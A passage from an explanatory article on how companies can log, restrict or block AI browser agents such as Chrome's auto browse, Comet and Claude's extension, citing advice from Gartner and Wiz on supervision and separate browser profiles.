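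Employees can see the agent's visits in Chrome's history, where Chrome labels background pages that the agent opened. Berschadski doesn't mention a central log of each click and keystroke for administrators, or a setting to turn off auto browse across a company, although Google may offer these elsewhere. Such a log would help an employer investigate a leak, but it would also record a lot about employees, particularly if they read personal email in the same browser.

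An employer that can't see enough of what an agent does to supervise it can ban the agent. In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies' heads of security to block AI browsers for the time being, according to Wiz. Wiz says this fits a security-first approach but worries that it could turn security teams into a "Department of No". It quotes the security specialist Kane Narraway, who says blocking is probably advisable but companies need a plan for when it is no longer an option.

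Gartner's advice was reasonable when the products were new and employers had few ways to supervise them. It came before Google launched auto browse and before Anthropic published stronger results in 2026, so it's weak evidence about whether to block today's agents. The Philadelphia incident and the gaps in the available logs still support caution.

Wiz recommends allowing agents only for low-stakes work, in separate browser profiles without work email or banking logins, and with confirmation requests left on. This limits the damage from unnoticed mistakes, but it also rules out many of the tasks companies would want an agent in a logged-in browser to do.

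Blocking agents selectively has also become harder. An administrator can keep Comet off work computers by refusing to install it, but Gemini's agent is built into a browser that many companies already use, and Claude's is an extension. Companies therefore have to control individual features and extensions as well as browsers.
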